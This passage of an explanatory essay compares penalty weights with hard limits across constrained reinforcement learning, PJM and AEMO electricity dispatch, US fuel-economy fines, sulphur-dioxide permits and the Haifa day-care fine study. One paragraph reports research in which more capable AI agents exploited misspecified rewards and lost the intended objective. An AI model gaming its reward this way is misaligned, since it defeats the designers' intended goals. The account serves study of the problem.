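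Small differences in these tables mean little, because results for the same baseline vary so much between papers. On PointGoal, the plain self-adjusting weight earned 9.4 in the C3PO comparison and 21.8 in this one, at almost the same cost. On Hopper, P3O earned 1,633 in the C3PO comparison and 1,255 in this one.

### What very large weights do to training

According to the theorem, hinge weights of 7 and 600 have the same optimum in the reservoir example. Reinforcement learning researchers nevertheless warn against large weights. Gao, Ding and colleagues (2024) write in *Exterior Penalty Policy Optimization with Penalty Metric Network under Constraints* that an excessive penalty produces a conservative policy that fails to explore, while a small one can't guarantee safety. Belouadah and colleagues add that large weights can amplify noise in the gradient, the estimated direction of improvement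 that training follows.

These warnings are consistent with the theorem, which describes the optimum but not how an optimizer reaches it. In the reservoir example, a large weight can make an agent too cautious in two ways, even though the optimum stays at 4.

The first is overshooting. Suppose the agent adjusts its draw by 0.01 times the slope of its penalized objective. Just below the limit, each step raises the draw by about 0.06. Just above it, with a weight of 60, one step lowers the draw by 0.54, and the agent then needs eight or nine steps to return to the limit.

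The second is noise. Suppose the agent takes very small steps, but its meter has a random error with a standard deviation of 0.2. Even when the true draw is below 4, some readings are above it and trigger the penalty. On average, the agent settles where

w × (chance that a reading is over the limit) = marginal reward.

At a weight of 60, that chance is about 10%, so the agent has to stay well below the limit.

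| Hinge weight | Average draw with large steps | Average draw with a noisy meter |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 7 | 4.03 | 4.19 |
| 12 | 4.00 | 4.00 |
| 60 | 3.77 | 3.75 |
| 600 | 2.17 | 3.54 |

A weight of 7 exceeds the threshold, yet the agent draws slightly too much. Large steps and inaccurate measurements can each cause an error like this. In both cases, the average draw is right when the weight is twice the shadow price. Smaller steps reduce the first error and better measurements reduce the second, but both make training slower or more expensive.

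Wolf, Fatkhullin and He (2026), in *Global Optimality for Constrained Exploration via Penalty Regularization*, measured how much slower. Their agents have no task reward. They try to visit as many different situations as evenly as possible, which the researchers measure by *entropy*, while obeying a limit. The penalty is squared, so it isn't exact. In a small grid world, they varied the weight by a factor of 20,000:

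| Weight | 0.005 | 0.01 | 0.1 | 1 | 10 | 100 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Epochs until training settled | 2,200 | 2,800 | 3,500 | 5,000 | 7,000 | 10,000 |

Once the weight was large enough to enforce the limit, raising it further barely changed the final entropy and mainly delayed convergence. Between weights of 1 and 100, the theoretical upper bound on the number of updates grows about fiftyfold, but the measured convergence time only doubled. In a second task, swinging up a pole on a moving cart, weights from 10 to 200 gave average entropies between 787 and 826, a range much smaller than the variation between runs.

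The fixed weight was also steadier than a self-adjusting one. Over the last 1,000 epochs in the grid world, it kept the excess at or below 0.01 in 92% of checks, compared with 51% for the self-adjusting weight. In the cart task, the figures were 94% and 53%. Wolf and colleagues had tuned the self-adjusting method first, so poor settings probably don't explain the difference.

Evidence that large weights make agents overly cautious is weaker. Belouadah and colleagues found that a self-adjusting weight that starts too high can keep the agent well under its budget for the rest of training. But that weight multiplies a linear penalty, and too large a weight on a linear penalty moves the optimum, so the result doesn't show what too large a weight on a hinge penalty would do.

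P3O's results are more relevant but mixed. At a weight of 20, P3O left slack in the constraint and earned very little reward in RacecarCircle and PointGoal, as an over-cautious agent would. But C3PO used a weight of 30 and earned far more on both, so the size of the weight can't be the whole explanation. The most direct evidence is Zhang and colleagues' own comparison of weights, in which they found no problem over a wide range.

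Gao and colleagues make the opposite criticism of P3O's hinge, that it is too weak when the violation is large. They also argue that its kink gives the optimizer poor information near the limit, where the best policy often lies. Their algorithm uses a linear penalty for small violations, a squared penalty for large ones and an equal mix of the two in between. It also smooths the kink by replacing max(0, v) with log(1 + eᵛ), where v is the excess over the budget (negative when under budget). In one navigation task, this smoothing made training more stable.

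However, the rounded penalty is no longer exact. Its slope is half the full slope at the limit and stays positive below it, so a large weight leaves some of the budget unused even without noise. This is consistent with Belouadah and colleagues' comparison, in which Gao and colleagues' method used only about half the budget on four of the five running tasks. The comparison didn't vary the weight, so other features of the method may have contributed.

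### Does a fixed weight fail as agents improve?

A fixed penalty weight that keeps a weak agent within its limit may fail to restrain a stronger one, because the stronger agent's new options can raise the threshold.

The best-known experiment on a related question is in *The Effects of Reward Misspecification* (2022), by Pan, Bhatia and Steinhardt. They built four environments, including a traffic simulation and a model of a pandemic response, and trained agents on rewards that differed from the intended ones. Some of these rewards had the right terms but the wrong weights. Pan and his colleagues also varied the agents' capability, for example by changing the neural network's size and the training time. More capable agents often earned more of the reward they were trained on and less of the intended one. In some cases, the intended reward dropped sharply once capability passed a certain point.

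The ratio formula predicts a sharp drop when an agent discovers an option whose gain per unit of violation is larger than the weight. But the experiment didn't test a penalty that had been exact for a weaker agent. The misweighted rewards were wrong from the start, and there was no hard limit to compare them with. Some of the other rewards measured the wrong quantity, which no choice of weight can fix. The results therefore make the prediction more plausible but don't confirm it.

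The later experiments in this section mostly compare algorithms rather than agents of different ability. One of Zhang and colleagues' tasks comes closer to the second kind of comparison, because the agent's abilities changed during training. At first, the agent hardly ever hit the pillars, one kind of obstacle, because random movements rarely took it that far. The limit on hitting them therefore didn't restrict it. As the agent learned to move faster, it became more likely to exceed the limit, but the same fixed penalty weight still kept the trained agent within it.

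P3O's rescaling of advantages may help explain this. In raw units, the threshold varies widely between tasks, so the same weight can have very different effects. In the C3PO paper's results, the agent without a limit gains about 3.7 more units of reward than the best feasible agent per unit of excess cost in HalfCheetah, but only 0.34 in Humanoid. P3O divides the reward advantages by their standard deviation, so if a better agent earns twice as much from everything, the weight it needs stays the same.

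Clipping also limits how much any single update can raise the reward part of the objective. With a standard deviation of 1 and a clip of 20%, the limit is 0.2. At a weight of 20, an agent within its budget therefore can't gain from an update estimated to exceed the budget by more than 0.01, in the units of the penalty. As in Nayebi's safety proof, a ceiling on reward makes a finite weight sufficient for all but the smallest violations.

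This protection depends on rescaling the rewards at every update, so a "fixed" weight of 20 changes when measured in units of the original reward. A weight fixed in the original units does not have this protection.

Researchers could test this directly by choosing a hinge weight that works for a small agent, keeping it fixed in the original units, and then increasing the agent's size, training time or range of actions. They would also need to record the largest gain per unit of violation that each agent finds, to tell whether a failure came from a higher threshold or from unstable training.

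## Penalty prices in electricity dispatch

Electricity grid operators use optimizers throughout the day to decide which power plants should run. Some publish both the penalty weights and the resulting prices, so outsiders can often see whether a penalty kept the dispatch within the limit it was meant to enforce. Two examples are PJM, which manages the grid in 13 US states and the District of Columbia, and the Australian Energy Market Operator (AEMO).

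### How PJM puts a price on a limit

Every few minutes, PJM's software uses power plants' offer prices to search for the cheapest combination that meets demand without overloading a transmission line. When a line is full, the software has to replace some cheap power with more expensive power that reaches customers by another route. The cost of taking one more megawatt (MW) off the line is the limit's shadow price, which becomes part of the local price of electricity.

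PJM enforces these limits with hinge penalties because sometimes no dispatch satisfies all of them. The software adds a fixed amount, the *penalty factor*, to the total cost for each megawatt-hour (MWh) over a limit. Marcino and Canchi (2018), in *Transmission Constraint Control Logic and Penalty Factors*, list three possible outcomes. The shadow price is zero if the flow is below the limit, positive but less than the penalty factor if the flow is at the limit, and equal to the penalty factor if the flow is above the limit.

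In the first case, the price is zero by complementary slackness. In the third case, one more MW of capacity would reduce the violation by one MW and save the penalty on that MW, so the price must equal the penalty factor.

Relieving a line can cost much more than the power itself. Suppose power normally costs $50 per MWh, and a plant near the full line offers power at $200. If each extra MW from this plant reduces the flow on the line by only 0.1 MW, relief costs (200 − 50)/0.1 = $1,500 per MWh. A second plant has the same effect on the line but offers power at $300, so relief from it costs $2,500 per MWh. PJM's penalty factor is $2,000 per MWh, so dispatch would use the first plant but would let the flow exceed the line's limit before using the second.

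Suppose the line's limit is 100 MW and the first plant can reduce the line's flow by at most 20 MW. The outcome then depends on how much the line would carry without a limit.

| Flow with no limit | Relief from first plant | Relief from second plant | Actual flow | Shadow price |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 90 MW | 0 | 0 | 90 MW | $0 |
| 115 MW | 15 MW | 0 | 100 MW | $1,500 |
| 130 MW | 20 MW | 0 | 110 MW | $2,000 |

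In the last row, the second plant could remove the remaining 10 MW for $25,000 an hour. The penalty for leaving them is $20,000, so the software overloads the line. With any factor above $2,500, the software would use the second plant and keep the line within its limit, so $2,500 is the threshold weight. With a factor below $1,500, it would use neither plant.

PJM can therefore use the price to check whether the penalty factor was large enough. A price of $1,500 means that it was, with $500 to spare. A price of $2,000 normally means that relief cost more than $2,000 or that none was left.

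### Why the day-ahead factor is fifteen times higher

PJM plans each day's generation the day before, then corrects the plan in real time. Under PJM's *Transmission Constraint Penalty Factors*, a section of its market rules, the default factor is $30,000 per MWh when the software plans the next day's dispatch. It is $2,000 in a separate calculation of day-ahead prices, and also $2,000 in real time. (Limits that PJM manages jointly with a neighbouring grid have a real-time default of $1,000.)

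The $30,000 factor is meant to produce a workable plan, not to set prices. The real-time factor sets the price whenever the software can't hold a limit for less, so it is also the most PJM will pay to relieve a line. Marcino and Canchi explain that PJM chose $2,000 because most limits had historically cost less than that to enforce. Even so, they report that flows exceeded 11% of PJM's internal transmission limits on average.

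A very high penalty factor makes the software use plants that barely reduce the flow on an overloaded line. Suppose a plant's power costs $100 more than the power it replaces. At a factor of $2,000, the software uses this plant only if each extra MW it generates reduces the line's flow by at least 0.05 MW. At $30,000, a reduction of about 0.0033 MW is enough, so the software may move 300 MW of generation to reduce the flow by 1 MW.

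This may be one reason PJM makes exceptions. On 27 January 2026, during a severe winter storm, PJM (2026) announced that the day-ahead dispatch factor for six limits would drop to $2,000 the next day. It said these limits made it hard to reach valid day-ahead solutions. PJM has posted similar notices since November 2022. It evidently needs an upper bound on the weight for some limits, although the exact penalty theorem sets none.

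Operators can also change the real-time factor for a single limit. According to PJM's *Transmission Constraint Penalty Factor Adjustment Guidelines* (2018), they may raise it when the only plants that could help cost more than the default. They typically set it 25% above the cost of the plant they need, because that cost moves with the price of electricity. In the example above, they would set the factor at $3,125 to bring in the second plant. They may also lower the factor so that an expensive plant that gives almost no relief doesn't set the price.

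### A limit that PJM could not meet

No penalty factor can bring the line within its limit if every plant that could help is already running at full output. Suppose the line is still 10 MW over its 100 MW limit. A factor of $2,000 adds $20,000 an hour to the software's total cost, and a factor of $30,000 adds $300,000, but the line carries 110 MW either way. Once the factor exceeds the cost of all available relief, increasing it further raises the price without reducing the overload.

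This happened in 2022 on the Northern Neck, a peninsula in Virginia with three transmission lines. In January, PJM took one line out of service for an upgrade that it expected to take about two years. The other two soon reached their limits, and only one set of local turbines could reduce the flow on them. In the early morning, even the turbines' full output wasn't enough, so the penalty factor set the price. Later in the day, solar power often brought the flow back within the limits.

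The congestion part of the price swung between almost zero and $2,000. The penalty factor set that part in 334 five-minute intervals over two weeks, about 8% of the total, according to the federal appeals court ruling *Citadel FNGE Ltd. v. Federal Energy Regulatory Commission* (D.C. Circuit, 2023).

A high price can still have an effect outside the software, by encouraging people to build plants and lines or to use less electricity. PJM argued that it would do neither on the Northern Neck, because a new plant would open only after the upgrade was finished, too late to be needed, and customers hardly reduced their use when prices rose. The Federal Energy Regulatory Commission (FERC) agreed and suspended the penalty factor there in February 2022. Citadel, an energy trading firm, challenged the decision.

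The court upheld FERC's decision by two votes to one. It accepted FERC's reasoning that the penalty raised prices without any corresponding benefit.

The dissenting judge pointed to evidence that the penalty might have worked. Dominion, the local utility, had brought forward upgrades to one of the other two lines and finished them in April 2022, and congestion then decreased. The judge thought FERC should have explained why this wasn't the kind of investment the penalty was meant to encourage. The majority didn't decide the point, because Citadel hadn't properly raised it with FERC. PJM described the upgrades as routine and already planned. Milder weather had also reduced congestion before the work began, so the timing alone doesn't show what the penalty achieved.

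### Moving the limit to change the price

While the factor was suspended, PJM set the line limit in the software at a level where the offers of the plants providing relief determined the price on the Northern Neck.

Until 2019, PJM used a similar method across its whole grid. In an example from Marcino and Canchi, a line has a limit of 90 MW but carries 95 MW, and the price is $2,000. The software then raises the limit to 95 MW and solves the problem again. The flow is still 95 MW, but the price drops to $1,200 and the recorded violation to zero.

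Marcino and Canchi warned that such prices can understate a local shortage. PJM and its market monitor proposed in the *Executive Summary for Package A* (2018) to stop relaxing the limits and let the penalty factor set the price. The change took effect in February 2019.

PJM can also lower a limit by setting its software's target below the line's full rating, which gives operators a safety margin. Monitoring Analytics, the firm that monitors PJM's markets, puts the typical reduction at 5% in its *Market Monitor Report* (2026).

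In the two-plant example, suppose the line would carry 118 MW with no limit. With a limit of 100 MW, the first plant removes 18 MW and the price is $1,500. If PJM lowers the limit to 95 MW, the first plant removes its maximum of 20 MW, which leaves 98 MW on the line. The software records a 3 MW violation, and the price rises to $2,000, although the line is still within its full rating.

In the first half of 2026, PJM's software recorded 22,551 violations, counting each limit once per market interval, up from 11,972 a year earlier. On the 500-kilovolt lines, the highest-volume group, PJM was using a reduced limit in 95% of the violations. Penalty factors accounted for $14.75 of the average price of $72.54 per MWh, or about $6.0 billion of the $29.4 billion total.

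Monitoring Analytics argues that PJM should not reduce limits without much better supporting analysis. The winter storm also caused many of the violations, so the increase in violations doesn't show that the $2,000 penalty price has become too low. A count of violations also means little unless we know where the operator set the limit.

### AEMO's priority order

AEMO deals with the unknown shadow price by using a price ceiling. In Australia's National Electricity Market, no plant can charge more than the *market price cap*. The AEMC, which makes the market's rules, set the cap at A$20,300 per MWh for the year to June 2026 and A$23,200 for the following year.

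AEMO's *Schedule of Constraint Violation Penalty Factors* (2024) sets nearly every penalty above the market price cap, as a multiple of it, so the penalties rise automatically with the cap. AEMO explains that a penalty below the cap could make the software break a limit while supply was still available at a price above the penalty. By contrast, PJM's real-time default penalty was $2,000 in 2018 and is still the same in 2026.

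Here are some examples from the schedule:

| Requirement | Multiple of the cap | Penalty per MWh at a cap of $20,300 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Equipment that is out of service stays at zero | 1,160 | $23.5 million |
| Flows stay within limits that protect equipment after a fault | 360 | $7.3 million |
| Supply equals demand in each region | 150 | $3.0 million |
| The grid stays stable | 35 | $710,500 |
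| Lines don't overheat | 30 | $609,000 |
| Reserves are large enough | 4 to 10 | $81,200 to $203,000 |

The order of the penalties determines which limit the software breaks first. If it can't satisfy every limit, it gives up reserves first, then overloads lines, then cuts off customers, and finally breaks the limits that protect equipment. Heating limits have lower penalties than stability limits because a line usually takes much longer than five minutes to overheat.

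These very large penalties mostly affect dispatch rather than bills. AEMO's *Policy and process documentation* describes a second run for when the software violates a limit. This run relaxes the limit and solves the problem again to remove the violation penalty from the price, which lets AEMO choose penalties solely for their relative order. PJM ended the same practice because it hid shortages.

### Why the multiples have to be so large

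A penalty just above the price cap would be enough if every MW from a plant took a full MW off the line. But suppose a plant that charges the price cap replaces free power, and each MW takes only 0.05 MW off the line. Taking a full MW off the line then costs 20 times the cap, which is still below the heating penalty of 30 times the cap. If each MW takes off only 0.02 MW, the cost is 50 times the cap and the software overloads the line instead. So AEMO's penalties make the software use all supply that can relieve the line for less than the penalty, but not all supply.

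The same arithmetic can reverse the priority order. Suppose the penalty is 150 per MW for cutting off customers and 360 per MW for exceeding an equipment limit. If cutting 1 MW of demand reduces the flow by only 0.3 MW, relieving the equipment limit by 1 MW incurs a penalty of 150/0.3 = 500. This is more than 360, so the software would exceed the equipment limit first, although that limit has the higher priority.

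Several smaller penalties can also add up to more than a large one. A plant can provide five kinds of reserve that raise the grid's frequency, with penalty multiples of 10, 9, 8, 6 and 4, which total 37. AEMO wants the software to give up all five at four plants before it cuts off customers. Four times 37 is 148, so AEMO set the multiple for cutting off customers at 150. A fifth plant would bring the total to 185, and the software could then cut off customers first.

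Higher up the schedule, AEMO also sets multiples only slightly above the total they have to outrank. An order to a plant to protect grid security has a multiple of 755, just above the combined 750 of two limits it might override. Another limit has a multiple of 1,130 because it has to outrank that order and a limit of 370 together, which total 1,125. Nayebi's weights for an AI agent's safety terms follow the same principle.

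AEMO deliberately sets a few penalties low enough that the software can violate a limit when meeting it would cost too much. Before a planned outage, for example, AEMO has to reduce the flow on a line step by step. A firm limit with a multiple of 26 sets the slowest acceptable pace, and a softer limit sets a faster one. AEMO sets the softer limit's penalty equal to the latest forecast of the shadow price, up to the price cap. The software then reduces the flow quickly if this costs no more than forecast, and more slowly if it would cause a price spike.

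The high penalties on reserves also affect what sellers can charge. The Australian Energy Regulator's *Electricity prices above $5,000 per MWh* (2025) describes a line outage that forced South Australia to supply its own one-second reserves. Their price reached $19,841 per MW in August 2025. The penalty for falling short was much higher, at 9 times the price cap, or $182,700, so the software bought the reserves, as AEMO intended.

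South Australia needed about 101 MW on average, and the suppliers other than AGL Energy and Neoen had only about 90 MW in total. The software therefore had to buy from at least one of those two firms, and they set all the high prices. A penalty large enough to enforce a limit also makes the optimizer buy at almost any price. In this market, the price cap limits what sellers can charge, and a separate rule lowered the cap on reserves to $600 after nearly two weeks of repeated high prices that month.

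### Corrections to the penalties

When a new constraint is added, its penalty must be ranked against the existing ones. *Update to Constraint Violation Penalty (CVP) Factors* (McArdle, 2025) reproduces AEMO's notice of a change on 19 September 2025. AEMO added a limit for periods of very low grid demand and gave it a penalty multiple of 3, which would rank it just below the lowest-ranked reserves in the 2024 schedule. AEMO also changed the penalties on plants' energy limits, because those limits could conflict with the capacity the plants had offered. It published a new version of the full schedule that December.

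AEMO reports how often the software in its separate Western Australian market relaxes a limit. Its *WEM Relaxed Constraints* (2025) counts 9,127 relaxations from April to June 2025, although 70% of the five-minute intervals had none. Limits on how fast plants can increase output account for 8,817 of them, and network limits for only 201. Relaxations of the limits on output increases fell from 4,467 in May to 89 in June. The total is therefore a poor measure of how often the grid's lines were over their limits.

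Later that year, AEMO had to correct the Western Australian penalties three times in five weeks. AEMO's *Urgent Changes to the Dispatch Algorithm* gives the reasons:

- On 30 October, AEMO changed six penalties because the software was breaking safe limits. It should have reduced the size of the largest sudden loss that the grid had to be ready for.
- On 5 November, AEMO changed three others because the software was switching off plants that should have stayed on at their minimum output.
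- On 4 December, AEMO restored four of the six October penalties to their old values and changed two of the November ones again. The software was still switching off plants in some unusual cases.

AEMO could identify these errors because it knew what the software should have done. The difficulty was the size of the penalties relative to one another. They weren't simply too small, since raising some of them in October contributed to a problem that AEMO had to fix in December.

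### Why dispatch suits exact penalties

Grid operators know most of what the ratio formula requires. Plants submit their offers in advance, Australia caps the offer prices, and engineers can estimate how much each plant affects each line. AEMO's software solves a linear program, so the convex theorem applies and the solver can find the true optimum. Some of PJM's decisions, such as whether to start a plant, are whole-number choices, but the rest of its problem is close to linear. Under these conditions, the penalties work as the theorem predicts.

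A designer who trains an AI system on a learned reward has much less information for choosing a penalty weight, because nobody has a list of the system's options with a value for each. A capable AI system may also find new options that raise the weight required, whereas dispatch software can't invent a new way to move electricity around a full line. Evidence from dispatch therefore doesn't show how large a weight the designer would need.

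## Fines that firms and people treat as prices or as limits

Dispatch software responds only to the penalties in its objective, but a firm that faces a fine also has to consider lawsuits, politicians and its reputation, and it can lobby to change the fine. This makes fines harder to study, but economists have compared a few of them with the shadow price of the limit they enforce. One is the American fine on carmakers whose vehicles use too much fuel.

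### Fifty dollars per mile per gallon

Since the 1970s, Corporate Average Fuel Economy (CAFE) standards have set a minimum average mileage, in miles per gallon (mpg), for the new vehicles that each manufacturer sells in a model year. Cars and light trucks have separate standards. According to Jacobsen (2012), in *Evaluating U.S. Fuel Economy Standards*, the car standard stayed at 27.5 mpg from 1990 to 2010, and a manufacturer that fell short owed $50 for each mpg of shortfall, for every vehicle in its fleet. The rate later rose to $55.

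The average is a harmonic mean, which weights inefficient vehicles more heavily. A fleet with equal numbers of 20-mpg and 30-mpg cars averages 24 mpg, not 25. That fleet falls 3.5 mpg short of the standard, so at $50 per mpg per car, a maker of 100,000 cars would owe $17.5 million.

This is a hinge penalty on the shortfall, with a weight of $50 per vehicle per mpg. A maker that beats the standard pays nothing and earns credits, which it can use to cover a shortfall in any of the next three years. A maker that falls short can also make up the difference within three years. The fine applies only to the shortfall that remains after that.

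### A shadow price from a loophole

The shadow price here is the extra profit per vehicle that a maker would earn if the standard were 1 mpg lower. Outsiders can't normally observe it, but Anderson and Sallee (2011), in *Using Loopholes to Reveal the Marginal Cost of Regulation*, estimated it from a loophole for vehicles that can run on ethanol as well as gasoline. The rules credited these vehicles with far better mileage than they achieved, so a maker could raise its official average by equipping vehicles to run on ethanol.

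Suppose the equipment costs $100 per vehicle, and fitting it to one vehicle in ten raises the official average by 0.5 mpg. Averaged over the whole fleet, that is $10 per vehicle for half an mpg, or $20 per mpg. If the maker could gain an mpg for $15 by selling more small cars, it would use the loophole less, and if every other method cost $30, it would use the loophole more. So if a maker uses only part of the loophole, its other methods must also cost about $20 per mpg.

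Anderson and Sallee estimate that tightening the standard by 1 mpg costs $9 to $27 per vehicle. (Their 2009 working paper, which covers US makers, gives $8 to $28.) The $55 fine was two to six times as large, so it was well above the threshold weight for these firms, and meeting the standard was cheaper than paying the fine.

The working paper argues that the fine should be an upper bound on the marginal cost of compliance, since a maker has no reason to spend $80 per vehicle to avoid a $55 fine. This bound applies to what a maker chooses to spend if the fine is the only cost of falling short. Meeting the standard can still cost more than the fine, just as relief on a power line can cost more than PJM's penalty factor.

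Jacobsen reads the low estimate as a sign that the standard hardly constrained makers in years when gasoline was expensive. He also says makers may have left part of the loophole unused because of poor decisions within the firms. In that case the cost of the loophole would be a poor guide to the cost of other methods, and the shadow price could be higher than the estimate.

Jacobsen found that the fuel-economy standard substantially changed what automakers sold in the late 1990s, when gasoline was cheap. The standard's shadow price seems to have moved with the price of gasoline, while the fine stayed almost the same.

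### Why some makers paid

Jacobsen divides manufacturers in that period into three groups. Some met the standard without trying. Ford, GM and Chrysler treated it as a limit and just met it, which reduced their profits somewhat. The rest fell short and treated the fine as a price to be paid, as European luxury makers regularly did.

One likely reason is a difference in shadow prices. Luxury car buyers will pay a lot for a powerful engine, and a maker that is 5 mpg short owes only $275 per car at $55 per mpg, which is little compared with the car's price.

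Jacobsen adds a second reason. His model includes both the fine and a fixed cost of being in violation at all, which stands for legal trouble, lost political influence and damage to a firm's image. This cost can differ between firms because a foreign company may need less goodwill in Washington, and a reputation for high fuel consumption may not hurt a sports car brand.

A fixed loss for any violation can enforce a limit even when the fine is too low to do so. Suppose the agent at the reservoir faces a hinge penalty of weight w and also loses a fixed amount H whenever it exceeds its limit. If w is below the shadow price of 6, the agent can gain at most (6 − w)²/2 from a violation, before subtracting H.

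| Hinge weight | Best violation | Fixed cost that prevents it |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 5 | 1 | More than 0.5 |
| 2 | 4 | More than 8 |
| 0 | 6 | More than 18 |

A firm's compliance doesn't prove that the fine was large enough, because the fine may not have deterred the firm without the fixed cost. But if returns diminish and a firm deliberately pays the fine, its shadow price must be higher than the fine.

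Jacobsen can't measure the fixed cost directly. He assumes it was large enough to explain why some firms complied and small enough to explain why others paid the fine. His model therefore can't test how much of Detroit's compliance in the 1990s came from the fine.

The luxury makers' choice also weakened the limit across the whole market. When Ford, GM and Chrysler sold fewer large, powerful vehicles to meet the standard, the other two groups sold more of them, which undid some of the fuel savings. Jacobsen finds that the American firms bore nearly all the lost profit.

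### Detroit starts to pay, and the fine disappears

New vehicles averaged 27.0 mpg in 2008, and the rules required 34.1 mpg by 2016. American makers began to miss the stricter standards. According to Claims Journal's *US Declares Biden Fuel Economy Rules Exceeded Legal Authority* (2025), GM paid $128.2 million for 2016 and 2017. Stellantis, which owns Chrysler, paid nearly $400 million for 2016 to 2019 and another $190.7 million for 2019 and 2020. Sidley's law firm note *Congress Eliminates Corporate Average Fuel Economy (CAFE) Penalties* puts the total for all makers at more than $1.1 billion for model years 2011 to 2020, so GM and Stellantis paid well over half.

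Two of the three companies that had treated the fine as a limit now treated it as a price. The tighter standards probably raised these two companies' shadow prices above the fine, though their fixed cost of violating may also have fallen.

Meanwhile, a federal appeals court ruled in August 2020 that the fine had to keep up with inflation, according to the Harvard Environmental and Energy Law Program's *Regulatory Tracker*. The regulator, the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), responded in January 2021 by delaying an increase until model year 2022, and environmental groups sued eleven days later. By 2024 the fine was $17 per tenth of an mpg, or $170 per mpg, about three times the old $55.

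In July 2025, Congress set the maximum fine for missing fuel economy standards to $0 but, as Sidley notes, left the standards in place. NHTSA then told automakers that they would face no fines for any model year back to 2022, according to Reuters' *US tells automakers they face no fuel economy penalties* (2025). Stellantis had publicly supported the proposal while the Senate was considering it.

In the exact penalty theorems, the agent takes the weight as given. A carmaker can try to change it, and a larger fine gives it more reason to try. At $170 per mpg per vehicle, a maker of a million vehicles that is 3 mpg short owes $510 million a year. If that firm can't cheaply meet the standard, lobbying may be its best investment. A designer who chooses a very large weight to be safe has to consider that a regulated party with political influence may lobby to reduce it.

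A fine of zero could in principle show how much of the makers' compliance came from the fixed cost, because nothing else would be left to enforce the standard. But the standards have changed too. In September 2026, NHTSA signed *The Safer Affordable Fuel-Efficient (SAFE) Vehicles Rule III* (2026), which amends the standards for model years 2022 to 2031. Associated Press' *Trump admin lowers fuel economy standards. Detroit automakers welcome change* (2026) reports that Ford, GM and Stellantis welcomed the looser rules. A fleet that missed the old standard may now meet the new one, even for past years. Carmakers also plan models years in advance, so the vehicles they have sold since July 2025 mostly reflect decisions made while the fine still existed. Their sales therefore don't yet show how they behave when only the fine is removed.

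### Two thousand dollars per ton of sulphur dioxide

The US Acid Rain Program, by contrast, fines power plants that emit more sulphur dioxide than their permits cover. Each plant must hold one permit, called an allowance, for every ton it emits, and plants can buy and sell permits. According to the regulatory website PolicyRisk, the 1990 law set the fine at $2,000 per excess ton. The amount rises with inflation every year, and the site's *EPA Hikes Fines for Polluting Power Plants* (2025) gives about $5,050 for 2025 and $5,200 for 2026. Permits have sold for far less than the fine.

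Trading permits can make one fine a limit for every firm, whereas the CAFE fine was a limit for some and a price for others. Suppose one plant can cut a ton for $100, another would have to spend $3,000, and a permit costs $300. Without trading, the second plant would rather pay a $2,000 fine than cut. With trading, it can buy a permit. Neither plant needs to spend more than $300 to cover its last ton, so $300 is the shadow price for both, and a single fine above that can act as a limit for both. The regulator doesn't have to know any plant's costs, because it can compare the fine with the permit price.

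The plant must also offset its excess emissions, and EPA's regulation *Excess Emissions* (2015) provides for deducting permits to do this. A plant that fails to buy a $300 permit therefore pays the $2,000 fine and still loses a permit, worth about $300 if prices hold steady. If the permit price triples to $900 and stays there, the violation costs about $2,900. The total penalty stays $2,000 above the shadow price without anyone having to recalculate it. It could fail to deter a violation only if permits were temporarily so scarce that a plant expected the price to fall by more than the fine.

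According to EPA's *Program Compliance and Market Activity*, the program and its successors have historically had "exceptionally high" rates of compliance, as the theorem predicts for a weight far above the threshold. But a plant that pays the fine can still face other penalties for the same violation, and under the statute, reproduced in OpenJurist's *42 USC 7651j*, a plant that fails to pay or to offset its excess emissions breaks the law again. The compliance record shows that these rules work together, but not whether a fine of, say, $500 would have been enough.

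### The day-care fine

In both cases, a larger fine should not increase violations. An agent that chose a larger violation under a fine would be paying more for an option it had turned down when there was no fine. So if violations rise after a fine is introduced, something else must have changed.

That happened in a field experiment that Gneezy and Rustichini (2000) describe in *A Fine is a Price*. They studied ten private day-care centres in Haifa, Israel, where some parents collected their children after the 4 p.m. closing time. For the first four weeks, the researchers only counted late arrivals. Six randomly chosen centres then announced a fine of 10 shekels (about $2.70) for each child collected more than ten minutes late, to be added to the monthly fee of 1,400 shekels. They cancelled the fine twelve weeks later without giving a reason. The other four centres never had a fine.

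The table gives the average number of late arrivals per centre per week, calculated from the published counts.

| Weeks | Six centres with the fine | Four centres without it |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 1–4, before the fine | 8.0 | 10.0 |
| 5–8, fine in force | 12.3 | 9.1 |
| 9–16, fine in force | 18.5 | 9.3 |
| 17–20, after the fine | 18.7 | 8.3 |

Late arrivals more than doubled and stayed high after the fine was removed. Because the fined centres were chosen at random and the others showed no such rise, this is better causal evidence than anything in the CAFE record.

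The fine was also low. A babysitter earned 15 to 20 shekels an hour, so half an hour of babysitting cost about as much as the fine. And since the fine was a flat amount, a parent who was already eleven minutes late paid nothing more for staying away longer. But a low fine explains only why lateness might not fall, not why it would rise, because being late had previously cost nothing.

Gneezy and Rustichini offer two main explanations. The first is that parents learned from the fine that the owner was lenient. Their contract didn't mention lateness, so they had to guess what would happen if they were late too often. Suppose a parent thought that each late pick-up carried a 1% chance of having the child expelled, and would have paid 2,000 shekels to avoid that. The expected cost of being late was then 20 shekels. In Gneezy and Rustichini's model, a strict owner would expel a child and only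 a lenient one would resort to a fine, so parents could infer from the announcement that the worst they faced was the 10-shekel fine, half the earlier expected cost. Cancelling the fine didn't make the owner seem strict again, so lateness stayed high.

This explanation keeps the penalty model and changes only the agent's beliefs. It also fits the gradual rise over the first few weeks, as parents tested how much lateness the centre would accept.

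The second explanation is that the fine changed the social norm. Parents had felt they shouldn't abuse the favour a teacher did them by staying late, but once there was a fine, they saw themselves as buying a service they could use as much as they liked. This explains why late pickups rose, but it less easily explains why they stayed high after the fine was removed, since the old norm might have returned with the old terms. To explain that, Gneezy and Rustichini have to add a further norm, "once a commodity, always a commodity". They concluded that their data couldn't rule out either explanation.

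They do have related evidence that a small payment can change how people see a task. In another experiment, they gave people 50 questions from an IQ test. Those who earned 0.10 shekels per correct answer did worse than those offered no payment per answer.

Some economists wanted the day-care result checked. Gneezy and Rustichini repeated the study in ten centres over 18 weeks and reported the results in *The Second Day-Care Center Study* (2005). At the suggestion of the economist Ariel Rubinstein, they arranged for him to be able to phone the managers about the study. Lateness again rose in the six centres with the fine, and this time it rose further after the fine ended. The new study also recorded each family separately and found that those who had been late most often before the fine increased their lateness the most.

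Later survey experiments found the opposite. People who read a description of a day-care centre said they would be late less often if it introduced a fine, and would return to their old habits when the fine ended. They also showed little sign of the changes in beliefs or norms that the two explanations require. But answering a question about lateness is different from leaving work on time, so these surveys cast more doubt on how general the effect is than on what happened in Haifa.

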